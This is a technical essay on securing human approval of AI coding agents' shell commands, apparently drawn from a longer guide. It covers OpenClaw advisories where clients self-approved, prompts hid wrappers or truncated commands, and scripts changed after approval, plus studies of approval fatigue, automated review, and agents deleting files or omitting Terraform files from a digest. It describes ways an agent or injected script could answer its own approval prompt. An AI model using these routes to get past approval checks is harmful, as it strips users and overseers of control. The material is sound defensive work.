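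According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-MQPW-46FH-299H* (2026), the flaw mattered mainly in shared or multi-client installations where the owner had deliberately given clients different scopes. A single user whose clients all had full rights was little affected. But separating the chat page from the approval window creates the kind of installation where the flaw mattered.

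OpenClaw's device pairing had a similar failure. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026), the `/pair approve` command did not pass the caller's scopes to the function that checked the approval. A client that could manage pairing but lacked administrator rights could therefore approve a device requesting administrator access. That device could then answer approval prompts or change the policy, because the administrator scope includes every other operator scope.

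The check worked only if each caller passed the right information, and this command left it out. Version 2026.3.28 fixed the flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-hc5h-pmr3-3497* (2026) says the omission had "reopened" an escalation through pairing, which suggests the developers had already closed this hole on another route. OSV lists a severity of 9.4 on CVSS version 4, and GitLab lists 8.8 on version 3.1.

OpenClaw currently lets clients grant an operator device only the scopes they hold themselves, and only an administrator can grant administrator access. Other developers can make such a rule harder to bypass by requiring the original caller's identity and scopes in the function that records an approval. The function should return an error if either is missing, so that a forgotten argument doesn't lead to an unwanted approval.

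To test the separation, a reviewer can create a client with only read and write access, leave a harmless command waiting for approval, and try to approve it from that client. The reviewer should try the direct endpoint, chat commands, buttons in chat apps and any general endpoint for calling tools. Every attempt should fail, and the command should still be waiting.

The client should then ask for the approvals scope. *Operator scopes* says that a paired device never gains broader access silently, but OpenClaw's guidance on network exposure conflicts with this. Turning off automatic local approval removes the doubt about whether a device could gain access that way.

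The limited chat page should also have its own device token and no copy of the gateway's shared token, because any request made with the shared token gets the full default set of scopes at the HTTP endpoints.

### Moving the approval window out of the page

Once the chat page can no longer approve commands, the approver needs another place to answer the prompt. The table compares four places. In every row except the first, the chat page has no approval scope.

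| Where the approver answers | Script in the chat page | Agent's own mouse and keyboard control | Malware under the user's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button in the chat page | Can answer | Can answer | Can answer |
| Native window on the same machine | Can't answer | May be able to answer | May be able to answer |
| Windows' secure desktop | Can't answer | Normally can't answer | Normally can't answer |
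| Second device | Can't answer | Can't answer unless the agent controls that device | May find credentials that let it answer |

A native approval window runs outside the browser, so scripts in a web page can't press its buttons. The window should show the command as plain text. Some desktop programs build their windows from web pages, and if the approval window reuses the chat view's code, it will have any XSS flaw that the code contains.

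Some agents can operate the mouse and keyboard, which weakens this arrangement. In OpenClaw, a user must first enable this feature, called Computer Control, on the machine, and someone must also approve it for a node. After that, each action requires only the write scope. A client that can't answer prompts might therefore be able to move the pointer to the approval window and click Allow. The safest course is to leave the feature off on any machine where approval prompts appear.

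### What Windows' secure desktop adds

Windows faced a similar problem with User Account Control (UAC), which asks for consent before a program gains administrator rights. By default, Windows dims the screen and shows the prompt on a secure desktop, a separate screen environment for trusted system processes. Programs on the user's ordinary desktop can't draw over the prompt or send clicks to it.

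A local agent can't use this protection directly, because Windows reserves the secure desktop for its own prompts. An agent could trigger a UAC prompt by starting a helper program with administrator rights, but the helper would then have those rights even if the command being approved doesn't need them. The prompt would also name the helper and its publisher, but the approver needs to see the agent's command.

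Windows users can turn off the secure desktop, which moves the prompt to an ordinary window. Microsoft also doesn't treat ordinary UAC as a firm security boundary, partly because a program running under an administrator's account may gain the same rights without showing the prompt. The design is still worth copying in how it denies the requesting program control over the window where the person answers.

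A security key or fingerprint reader can partly protect an approval prompt in a browser from injected scripts. Under the WebAuthn standard, a server can require a fresh signature that the device produces only after the user touches it. A script can request the signature, but the user still has to touch the device. The server should tie each signature to one approval record so that nobody can reuse it for a different command. An injected script can still change what the page displays, so the signature shows that a person was present but not which command that person saw.

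### Approving on a second device

A phone can show the command in its own app, where a script on the computer can't alter the display. The app should get the approval record directly from the agent's server and show the command itself. If it showed only a message such as "Your agent needs permission", the user would have to rely on the computer's screen to learn what the command is.

According to OpenClaw, its mobile setup gives the phone the read and write scopes and the scope for answering approvals, but not those for pairing or administration. Someone who steals an unlocked phone can't use these scopes to register more devices or change the gateway's configuration, but can both request a command and approve it. A phone used only for approvals would be safer without the write scope, and should require a fingerprint or passcode before it sends an approval.

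Adding phone approval achieves little if the chat page can still approve commands, because an injected script can answer the prompt before the user picks up the phone. The user has to remove the page's permission to approve. Commands should also fail when the phone is offline, since falling back to the chat page would let an injected script approve them again.

Sign-in systems have used phones in this way for years, and people sometimes approved a login that someone else had started. Number matching reduces this risk. The sign-in screen shows a short number, which the user has to type into the phone app to approve the login. A user who isn't signing in doesn't see the number, so they can't approve the login with a careless tap.

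For a local agent, the chat page could show a number beside the waiting command, and the phone could ask the user to type it. This would help a user who receives an unexpected prompt or has two agents waiting at once. But the number only links the phone's prompt to a screen. If an injected script controls that screen, it can show the number for its own command, just as a fake sign-in page can pass on a real number. The phone therefore has to show the full command next to the number box.

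## Making sure the approved command is the one that runs

Even when the right person answers from a device that no attacker controls, the command that runs may not be the one they meant to approve. The prompt may show something other than the command the server has stored, or the command or a file it uses may change after an accurate prompt is approved. These failures need separate repairs, because a clearer prompt can't prevent someone from editing the script after approval, and even a strict check before execution doesn't help an approver who saw only half the command. OpenClaw's maintainers have repaired several flaws of each kind.

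### When the prompt shows something else

Before version 2026.5.18, OpenClaw shortened very long commands in the approval prompt but ran the full text. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026), an approver could see a harmless beginning and approve an ending that never appeared on the screen. The developers had in effect treated shortening as a layout question, although the approver had only the displayed text to judge by. Only an authenticated caller could exploit the flaw, CVE-2026-53829. GitLab rates it 8.0 under CVSS 3.1, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53829* (2026) gives 8.5 under CVSS 4.

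Another flaw, CVE-2026-32971, could also affect short commands. Many commands begin with a wrapper, a program, such as a shell, that starts another program. OpenClaw recognised wrappers by their file names, extracted the inner command and showed only the inner command in the prompt for a node. OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026) explains that the full command still ran, including the wrapper. The developers had assumed that a program with a familiar wrapper's name was that wrapper, so the approver did not need to consider it. Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw has tied the approval to the exact arguments that will run and shown the inner command only as a secondary preview.

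Before version 2026.2.25, OpenClaw had a similar problem with spaces. It used the displayed text to identify what the user had approved, but the display trimmed spaces that the operating system treats as part of a program's name. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mxmg-3p7m-2ghr* (2026), a program other than the one displayed could therefore run. GitLab has withdrawn that advisory, but only because it duplicates another.

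### What the prompt has to show

In each case, the software made the command easier to read but lost something important. A prompt can still include a readable summary, but the approver also needs to see the exact command. Three rules follow for displaying it.

First, the prompt should show the exact argument list. The operating system receives a command as a list of separate items, beginning with the program's name. `ls "tax 2025"` lists one folder and `ls tax 2025` lists two, but they look identical if the prompt joins the items with spaces. Quoting each item or putting it on its own line keeps them distinct. The prompt should also show the working directory, the program's full path and the machine that will run it. OpenClaw's documentation from February already said that its confirmation window shows these details, along with the agent's identifier.

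The second rule is to mark unusual characters. Some characters are invisible or change the order in which text appears, so the prompt should replace them with visible codes. It should also mark line breaks and spaces at the end of an item.

The third is to refuse any command that the prompt cannot show in full. A scrolling box is acceptable if the approver can scroll to the end. If a phone notification or chat message doesn't have room for the whole command, it should omit the Allow button and direct the approver to a larger screen. OpenClaw's iPhone app forwards approval prompts to an Apple Watch, which offers "allow once" and "deny", so the watch needs its own test.

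*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) presents an approval prompt built on similar principles. The prompt shortens long values and adds a warning and a button to expand them. This is more convenient than refusing long values, but an approver can press Allow without expanding anything. The prompt also flags code passed directly to an interpreter and keeps the agent's own explanation in a collapsed box labelled as untrusted.

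They then compared this prompt, which is built from the actual request, with one written by the agent, using 15 language models as approvers. The requests were mostly for actions such as sending emails and making payments, and 23 contained an attack. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the prompt built from the request. With the latter, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mainly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The experiment had no human approvers, but it shows that an approver can't catch a change that the description leaves out.

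Of the ten agent products and frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues audited, only OpenClaw's prompt made invisible characters visible and capped the length. They read the code of version 2026.10.3 but did not run it. The cap alone doesn't show whether a longer command can still run, which is worth testing. OpenClaw's prompt also hides secrets such as passwords, which makes sense because the prompt may appear in a chat app. The prompt should mark where it has hidden something, and the approval record should still cover the real value. Otherwise, someone could change that value after the approval.

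### How OpenClaw's approval record works

A prompt may describe a command accurately when it appears, but the user may not answer until much later. By default, OpenClaw keeps a request pending for up to 30 minutes. For a command on a node, it uses the approval record in five steps to check that the command it runs is the one the user approved.

1. Before anyone sees a prompt, the software prepares one canonical plan. Besides the arguments, directory and executable path, it includes any environment settings.
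2. The gateway stores the plan in the approval record and gives the agent an identifier for the request. An answer sent by chat has to include that identifier, so a bare "approve" can't land on whichever command happens to be waiting.
3. If the command runs a script, the software also tries to take a snapshot of that one file.
4. Once the approver agrees, the gateway forwards the stored plan. According to OpenClaw, it rejects the run as a mismatch if the caller has since changed the command, its raw text, the directory, the agent or the session.
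5. The machine that runs the command checks the script again and denies the run if the file has changed.

Environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, were a late addition to what an approval covers. They can change what the program does, including which helper programs it calls. OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026) describes CVE-2026-32058, a flaw that let a caller with access to an approval's identifier reuse the approval with different environment variables. The developers had assumed that the other details were enough to identify what would run. Version 2026.2.26 requires every such approval to cover the arguments, the directory, the agent and session, and a hash of the environment. It also removed an older, looser comparison that the gateway could fall back on. The maintainers rated the flaw medium severity because most default single-user installations did not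 rely on these approvals.

A security fix can change the command that runs. In version 2026.3.1, code meant to harden approvals on nodes rewrote the arguments of some wrapped commands. GitLab's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026) reports that a command approved as harmless text could then run a different local script. The software has to do any rewriting before it records the plan, so that the approver sees the result. After that, it should either run the plan unchanged or refuse it.

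### Scripts that change while the prompt waits

The command `sh greet.sh` stays the same when someone edits `greet.sh`. Early versions of OpenClaw compared only the command, so a caller could get approval for one script and run another under the same name (CVE-2026-32921). According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), a fix on 7 March 2026 took snapshots for shell scripts and a few interpreters. The next day, a maintainer reviewing the fix found that it missed Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. A second fix on 9 March completed the repair, and version 2026.3.8 contains both fixes.

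That still left out programs that weren't on the list. OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) describes CVE-2026-32978, a flaw in which other script runners got no snapshot, so OpenClaw skipped the final check. Version 2026.3.11 added more runners and also reversed the default. OpenClaw now refuses to run an interpreter command on the basis of an approval unless it can identify exactly one local file for that command. The new default is the more lasting fix, because the next unfamiliar runner will lead to a refusal that someone will notice and report.

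OpenClaw has since extended the checks to programs. On the gateway, it records each wrapper and the final program before review and checks them again before launch. It compares only the path for programs in protected locations, but also compares a hash of the contents for programs that the user's account can modify. On nodes, the record kept while the prompt is waiting includes the main executable and one script, but not every program inside a shell wrapper. The node starts checking the others only when the approved command arrives, so it may not detect that someone replaced one during the wait.

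OpenClaw's maintainers call file binding "best-effort" and don't claim that it covers everything an interpreter may load. OpenClaw refuses to run package scripts and code passed on the command line when it can't find a single file to bind. The maintainers suggest running these in a sandbox, on a separate machine or in an explicitly trusted setup. A developer who runs package scripts all day may turn prompts off, so the refusal message should suggest the sandbox first.

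### When a script reads other files

Binding one file is enough only if the command reads no other files. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied this problem in the histories of 20 public code repositories. For each repository, he chose a file that a person might approve, usually one that starts a build or a deployment, and worked out by hand which other files it leads to. Of 5,251 changes, 542 altered at least one file that the run would read. In 296 of those 542 (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same.

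All of these were ordinary edits with no attacker involved. The figure depends heavily on a few projects. Three repositories supplied 203 of the 296 cases, and without the one that supplied the most, the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also chose repositories whose approved file relied on others, so the rate for all scripts is probably lower. But the result still shows that one unchanged file does not prove that the job is unchanged.

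The record can instead cover every file the run reads, or an exact snapshot of the whole project. A snapshot is simpler and misses nothing in the project, but any later edit ends the approval. That is fine when the approval covers one run. For a standing permission, Hossen found that covering only the relevant files would have required asking again after about one change in ten.

The hard part is listing the files. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to supply a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the relevant files. In 59 of 62 runs, the digest covered all the files he had identified. Two of the other runs involved a deployment with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud services from text files. In both, the agent computed the digest correctly but included none of the Terraform files, so a server that trusted the digest would have accepted any change to the deployment.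 Hossen concludes that the software enforcing the approval should compute the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can check, such as the tool's own record of its inputs or a reviewed list in the project. The agent's list can still serve as a suggestion.

### A worked record

Suppose a Mac user called Sam has a script, `greet.sh`, whose only line is `echo hello`. The agent asks to run it, and the server creates this record:

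```
arguments         ["sh", "greet.sh"]
directory         /Users/sam/approval-test
executable path   /bin/sh
environment       no changes
file digest       greet.sh, SHA-256: 4c1f...e09a
session           test-7
one-time number   83d0...51bb
expiry            14:15 (15 minutes after the request)
```

The digest and the one-time number are invented and shortened here. When Sam answers, the server adds his identity, the decision and the time. The design resembles one in *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agents, which also uses a 15-minute expiry and a one-time random number.

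Just before launch, the server finds `sh` again, recomputes the digest and compares the results with the record. The table lists four changes that could happen after Sam's approval, each detectable through only one field.

| Change after approval | Field that catches it | Fields that still match |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits `greet.sh` to print "goodbye" | File digest | Arguments, directory, executable path |
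| The caller asks to run the command in another folder that has an identical `greet.sh` | Directory | Arguments, executable path, file digest |
| The name `sh` now leads to a different program | Executable path | Arguments, directory, file digest |
| The caller submits the approved request a second time | One-time number | All the others |

The change of folder doesn't affect a greeting, but it would affect a script that deletes temporary files in the folder where it runs. The session field prevents another conversation with the same agent from using Sam's approval. The expiry leaves less time for changes that the record doesn't cover, such as a new version of a data file that the script reads.

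The server has to mark the one-time number as used before the command starts. Otherwise, two copies of the request could arrive together and both run. The server should also store used numbers apart from the agent's saved state. Kodathala and colleagues found five products in which an approval worked a second time after someone restored an earlier copy of that state.

A short gap remains between computing the digest and `sh` opening the file, so Hossen's definition requires the software to run the same content it checked. One way is to copy the script to a place the agent cannot write to, then check and run the copy. Scripts that look for other files beside themselves may need the whole folder copied.

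For the same reason, the agent must not have access to the record itself. Kodathala and colleagues measured how firmly eight approval mechanisms tied approvals to actions. Three ran only what the user had approved. A fourth, in Google's Agent Development Kit, resisted changed requests but did not protect against someone who could write to its stored sessions. In the other four, a program that resumed the task, a later piece of code or an altered message history could change what ran. LangGraph and Agno, two frameworks for building agents, ran whatever arguments were in the saved state when the task resumed.

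### The same rule in banking and digital wallets

Banks faced this problem when malware began to alter payments on customers' computers. Their rule is "what you see is what you sign", which means that the customer must be able to read the important details of a payment and the authorisation must apply only to those details. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, gives the example of a wire transfer, where the customer should be able to identify the target account and the amount. European payment rules also require the customer's code to be tied to the payee and the amount, so that changing either one makes the code invalid.

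Much of OWASP's advice carries over to an approval record. The server should create and store the details, so that the customer's computer cannot alter them. If the details change, the authorisation has to start again. A final check should come immediately before execution, and each authorisation should be unique and expire quickly. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the final check to agents that use a browser. Its design records the recipient and amount that the person approved, compares them with the request as it leaves the browser, and requires new approval if they differ.

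An approval prompt for a shell command should show the whole command or reject it. No part is safe to omit in general, because a single character anywhere in the command can change which files it affects. Payments are easier to summarise. OWASP accepts that a small device may show only the amount and part of the account number, since those details identify most of what matters in a transfer.

A closer parallel is blind signing, in which the owner of a digital wallet approves a blockchain transaction encoded as data they cannot read. *Clear Signing overview*, from the hardware wallet maker Ledger, describes translating that data into plain language on the device's own secure screen. Approving `sh greet.sh` without seeing the script is much like blind signing. The prompt can let the approver read the script, but it should take the contents from the same snapshot as the digest. Otherwise, the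 approver may read one version and approve another. If the prompt translates a command, it must still show the original. OpenClaw's flaw with inner commands came from showing only a more readable version.

### What no record can settle

A script can download more code and run it. Installing a software package often works this way. The script's arguments, path and digest still match the record, but the approver hasn't seen the downloaded code, which may change between runs. Splitting the job into two commands fixes this. The first only downloads the file, and the second runs it under an approval that includes the file's digest. For packages, a lockfile, which lists exact versions and digests, gives similar protection if the installer enforces it and the record covers the lockfile. Where neither is practical, only a sandbox limits what the downloaded code can do.

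A command's effect can also change between approval and execution. "Delete every branch that has been merged" may affect different branches at three o'clock than at two. The UT Austin lecture deals with this by adding preconditions to the record, such as the current version of the project, and checking them again just before the command runs. For the branches, it would be better to replace the general command with one that names each branch. A remote service can still change between the last check and the action. Protecting against that requires the service itself to accept a condition with the request and refuse the request if the condition no longer holds.

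Nor can a record show whether the approver understood an accurate prompt.

### Checks with harmless commands

The evaluator should use a test installation with `ask` set to `always` and repeat the display checks everywhere a prompt can appear, including phones and chat apps. As a control, the evaluator should approve `sh greet.sh` with nothing changed and check that it prints "hello".

Four commands test the display:

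- `printf '[%s]\n' "a b" c` should appear with `a b` as a single item.
- `/usr/bin/env date` should appear in full. If the prompt shows only `date`, it has dropped the wrapper.
- `echo` followed by two words with a non-breaking space between them should appear with that space marked.
- `echo` followed by every number from 1 to 5000 comes to about 24,000 characters. The approver should be able to read as far as 5000, or the software should refuse the command.

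Most of the remaining checks change something between the request and the run. The evaluator should judge them by what the command printed, not by error messages.

1. Request `sh greet.sh`, change "hello" to "goodbye" in the script, then approve. Neither word should appear.
2. Create a harmless program called `hello-test` and request it by name. While the prompt is open, put another harmless program with the same name in a folder that the system searches first. After the approval, the second program should not run. The product may either refuse or run the original.
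3. With a test client, get approval for a command and resubmit it with a different directory, then with an extra environment variable. The server should reject both, or ignore the changes and run the stored plan.
4. Submit a completed approval again. The command should not run twice. If the product can restore saved sessions, restore one from before the run and try once more.
5. Let a request expire and then approve it. Nothing should run.
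6. Make `greet.sh` print the contents of a second file, `name.txt`, and edit that file while the prompt is open. If the new name appears after the approval, the record doesn't cover files that the script reads. OpenClaw's documented limits suggest that it would appear there, and a team that depends on multi-file scripts should then run them from a fixed snapshot of the project.

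## How well people judge approval prompts

An accurate approval prompt protects the user only if the approver refuses the commands that should not run. Two rates describe how well approvers judge commands: the share of bad commands they refuse and the share of harmless commands they approve. Both matter, because someone who refuses everything stops every bad command but gets no work done. In ordinary use nobody has a list of which commands were bad, so researchers measure the first rate by showing people commands known to be bad.

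### Anthropic's test with dangerous commands

The largest test of this kind is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they worked in a test environment and answered approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval could not cause damage. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the test was about approvals.

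Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated review, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

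Testers rarely caught the commands that auto mode missed. They refused only about 5% of the commands it allowed (6 of 116), compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is hardly better than auto mode alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fading attention would fit this drop, but Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more of those who clicked fastest from the start.

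With this many testers, chance has little effect on the overall figure, which has a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. It is less certain that people behave the same way on their own machines. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm, which would make them look more careless than they are. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a real attacker could choose a command that looks less dangerous. Both would make the testers look better than ordinary users.

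Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't distinguish a few people who are always careful from many who are sometimes careful. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 89% figure rests on less evidence than it seems to, because a classifier will usually treat the same command the same way each time. The results also leave out how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode stopped.

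Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to support making auto mode the default, which lets its agent work longer without interruption. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection. An independent repeat of the test with human approvers would also help, though a modest bias would not reverse the result. Even if people on their own machines refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate.

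### What an approval rate shows

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts for individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the figure at 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well people judge approval prompts. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and 10 of the commands should not run. A perfect approver refuses those 10 and approves 99%. A careless approver who refuses 30 commands at random has a lower approval rate, 97%, but will usually catch none of the bad ones. Telling the two apart requires knowing which commands were bad, so the test with dangerous commands is much stronger evidence than the usage figures.

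The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. People may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of people who still see prompts may have changed. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. The approval rate covers only the prompts that remain. The group of people who see them will soon change again, because Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions from version 2.1.283.

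Users reject plans from Claude Code far more often, at 39%, so they evidently don't accept everything the agent proposes. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command. It describes the work before it starts, and a user may reject a safe plan because another approach would be better. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't show how many of the approved commands should have been refused.

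After 50 prompts, testers in the experiment refused about 5% of clearly dangerous commands, while ordinary users refuse about 3% of all commands. The two groups differ, but the similar rates suggest that by then the testers hardly distinguished dangerous commands from others.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Users working on a production database may well prefer to approve each command, and manual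 sessions would then contain more serious harm even if people judged the prompts well.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among people reviewing AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They compared each reviewer's early decisions with later ones and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments.

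Over the same period, approval rates for pull requests written by people fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The typical size of the agents' requests stayed the same. The reviewers may have learned, with good reason, to trust the agents more. Yu and colleagues think that approving out of habit as the workload grew fits the data better than trust alone, partly because requests were waiting longer in the queue. Even the later approval rate was far below the 97% for commands, and code reviewers were still refusing or holding back most of the agents' requests.

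People who use coding agents report the same change in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

- 47.7% said they read approval prompts carefully.
- 33.6% said they skimmed them.
- 20.6% said they approved by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

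One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. A user in a hurry may therefore miss a bad command even in the first prompt of the day. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants. A product that learns from past answers could grant lasting permission for something the user approved only out of fatigue.

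In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If people behave that way, more of Anthropic's testers should have noticed a clearly dangerous command. The respondents may have been more careful than most users, since they volunteered for a study about permissions. They may also have described how they mean to behave rather than how they do. Salerno and colleagues had no logs to check the answers against, and they suspect that the share who have become less careful is higher than reported.

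In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can't make up for this, because a command can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code.

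Developers in the survey who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This awareness may not have caused the difference, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Still, a talk about past incidents may not be enough to make a team review actions more closely. The survey recruited volunteers and kept only 203 of 583 submissions, after removing many that looked rushed, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general.

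### When bad requests are common

The people in Yan's experiment who had to approve every action refused bad requests more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers, despite having no software background.

Yan compared three permission designs in a study of 113 participants, who each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

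| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and sends the rest to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance for four types of action | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the third design, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the unwanted actions reached them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those 199 prompts. Before the task, participants had said that 56 of the unwanted actions should never happen, but they later approved 24 of them. The study can't show why. Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, so a satisfaction survey would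 not have revealed that one design blocked much less than the others.

Several things probably helped these participants do better than Anthropic's testers, including how common the bad requests were. When people approved every action, 7 of the 18 prompts (39%) went beyond the task, so they had something to refuse every two or three prompts and a reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after 50 or more ordinary ones.

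The sessions were also short, averaging about 11 minutes, and the prompts used plain language, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", that people can understand without knowing any shell commands. Participants even had some practice before the task, when they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. One of these described buying an optional pass that the user hadn't asked for.

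The share of bad requests can't fully explain how well people catch them. In the second design, the model had already allowed 8 required actions, so 7 of the remaining 10 prompts were for actions beyond the task. Participants still blocked slightly fewer of these actions than participants who were prompted for every action. No experiment described here changed only the share of bad requests, so its separate effect is unknown.

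The two studies also count different things as mistakes. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would be happy with. Excluding that call, the group refused about 68% of the actions that went beyond the task. Someone who allows $12 of travel insurance may want it, but people are much less likely to want a clearly dangerous command to run.

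If every third prompt in a training exercise is a trap, the team will therefore probably look more careful than it is in daily work.

### Prompts that don't explain enough

Some bad approvals happen because the prompt gives a careful reader too little information. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them from GitHub issues. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the others described working attacks or weaknesses.

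Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions ran with automatic approval, which users often turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, a prompt gave the approver too little information. Some reports had both problems.

People file these reports when something goes wrong, not when they refuse a bad command, so the collection can't show how often approvers fail. It does suggest that when review contributes to a reported problem, the cause is more often a missing prompt than an unclear one.

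Some of the unclear prompts were long. In one, a user had asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and the prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. The approver had to read the whole script to find that only one word would change. Other unclear prompts were as short as `python3 setup.py`, which has the same problem as `sh greet.sh`.

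### Prompts that show consequences

A command can also look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. An approver who sees only this request cannot tell that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

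*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better prompt would help in such cases. Each of 80 volunteers received 12 requests, half of them malicious, in one of four types of prompt, with 20 people per type.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
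| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last prompt stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It showed the user's original limit on the same screen and linked to the events that statement was based on. It didn't indicate whether the action broke the limit, so the approver still had to decide.

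Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Approvals of malicious requests fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when the same facts were arranged around the consequence. After adjustment for other differences, the estimated drop from the rearrangement was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise, so it may have had no effect on these approvals. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt.

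Developers can therefore be more confident about adding the exact action, the user's limits and the relevant history than about any particular layout. The consequence statement is still worth trying because people decided somewhat faster with it than with the full log.

The consequence statement takes longer to read. At the median speeds in the study, 50 decisions would take about 28 minutes with it and 14 minutes with the short description. The volunteers had only 12 decisions to make, and someone who faces 50 a day may begin to skim the longer prompt too.

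False alarms would also be a bigger problem in daily use, where most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, and approvers refuse the same shares of bad and harmless requests as they did with the consequence statement. They would stop about 8 of the bad requests, but also about 140 of the harmless ones. After many needless refusals, people would probably start approving more readily and let more bad requests through. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary the violation rate.

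The volunteers saw consequence statements that were always correct. A real product has to work out the consequences by recording what the agent does and where each file's contents come from. In a separate test, the system that Hossain and colleagues built for this detected 107 of 120 violations. If the system misses a violation, the prompt may leave out the fact the approver needs. The prompt should show where information is missing, because an approver may otherwise take a tidy summary to mean that nothing is wrong.

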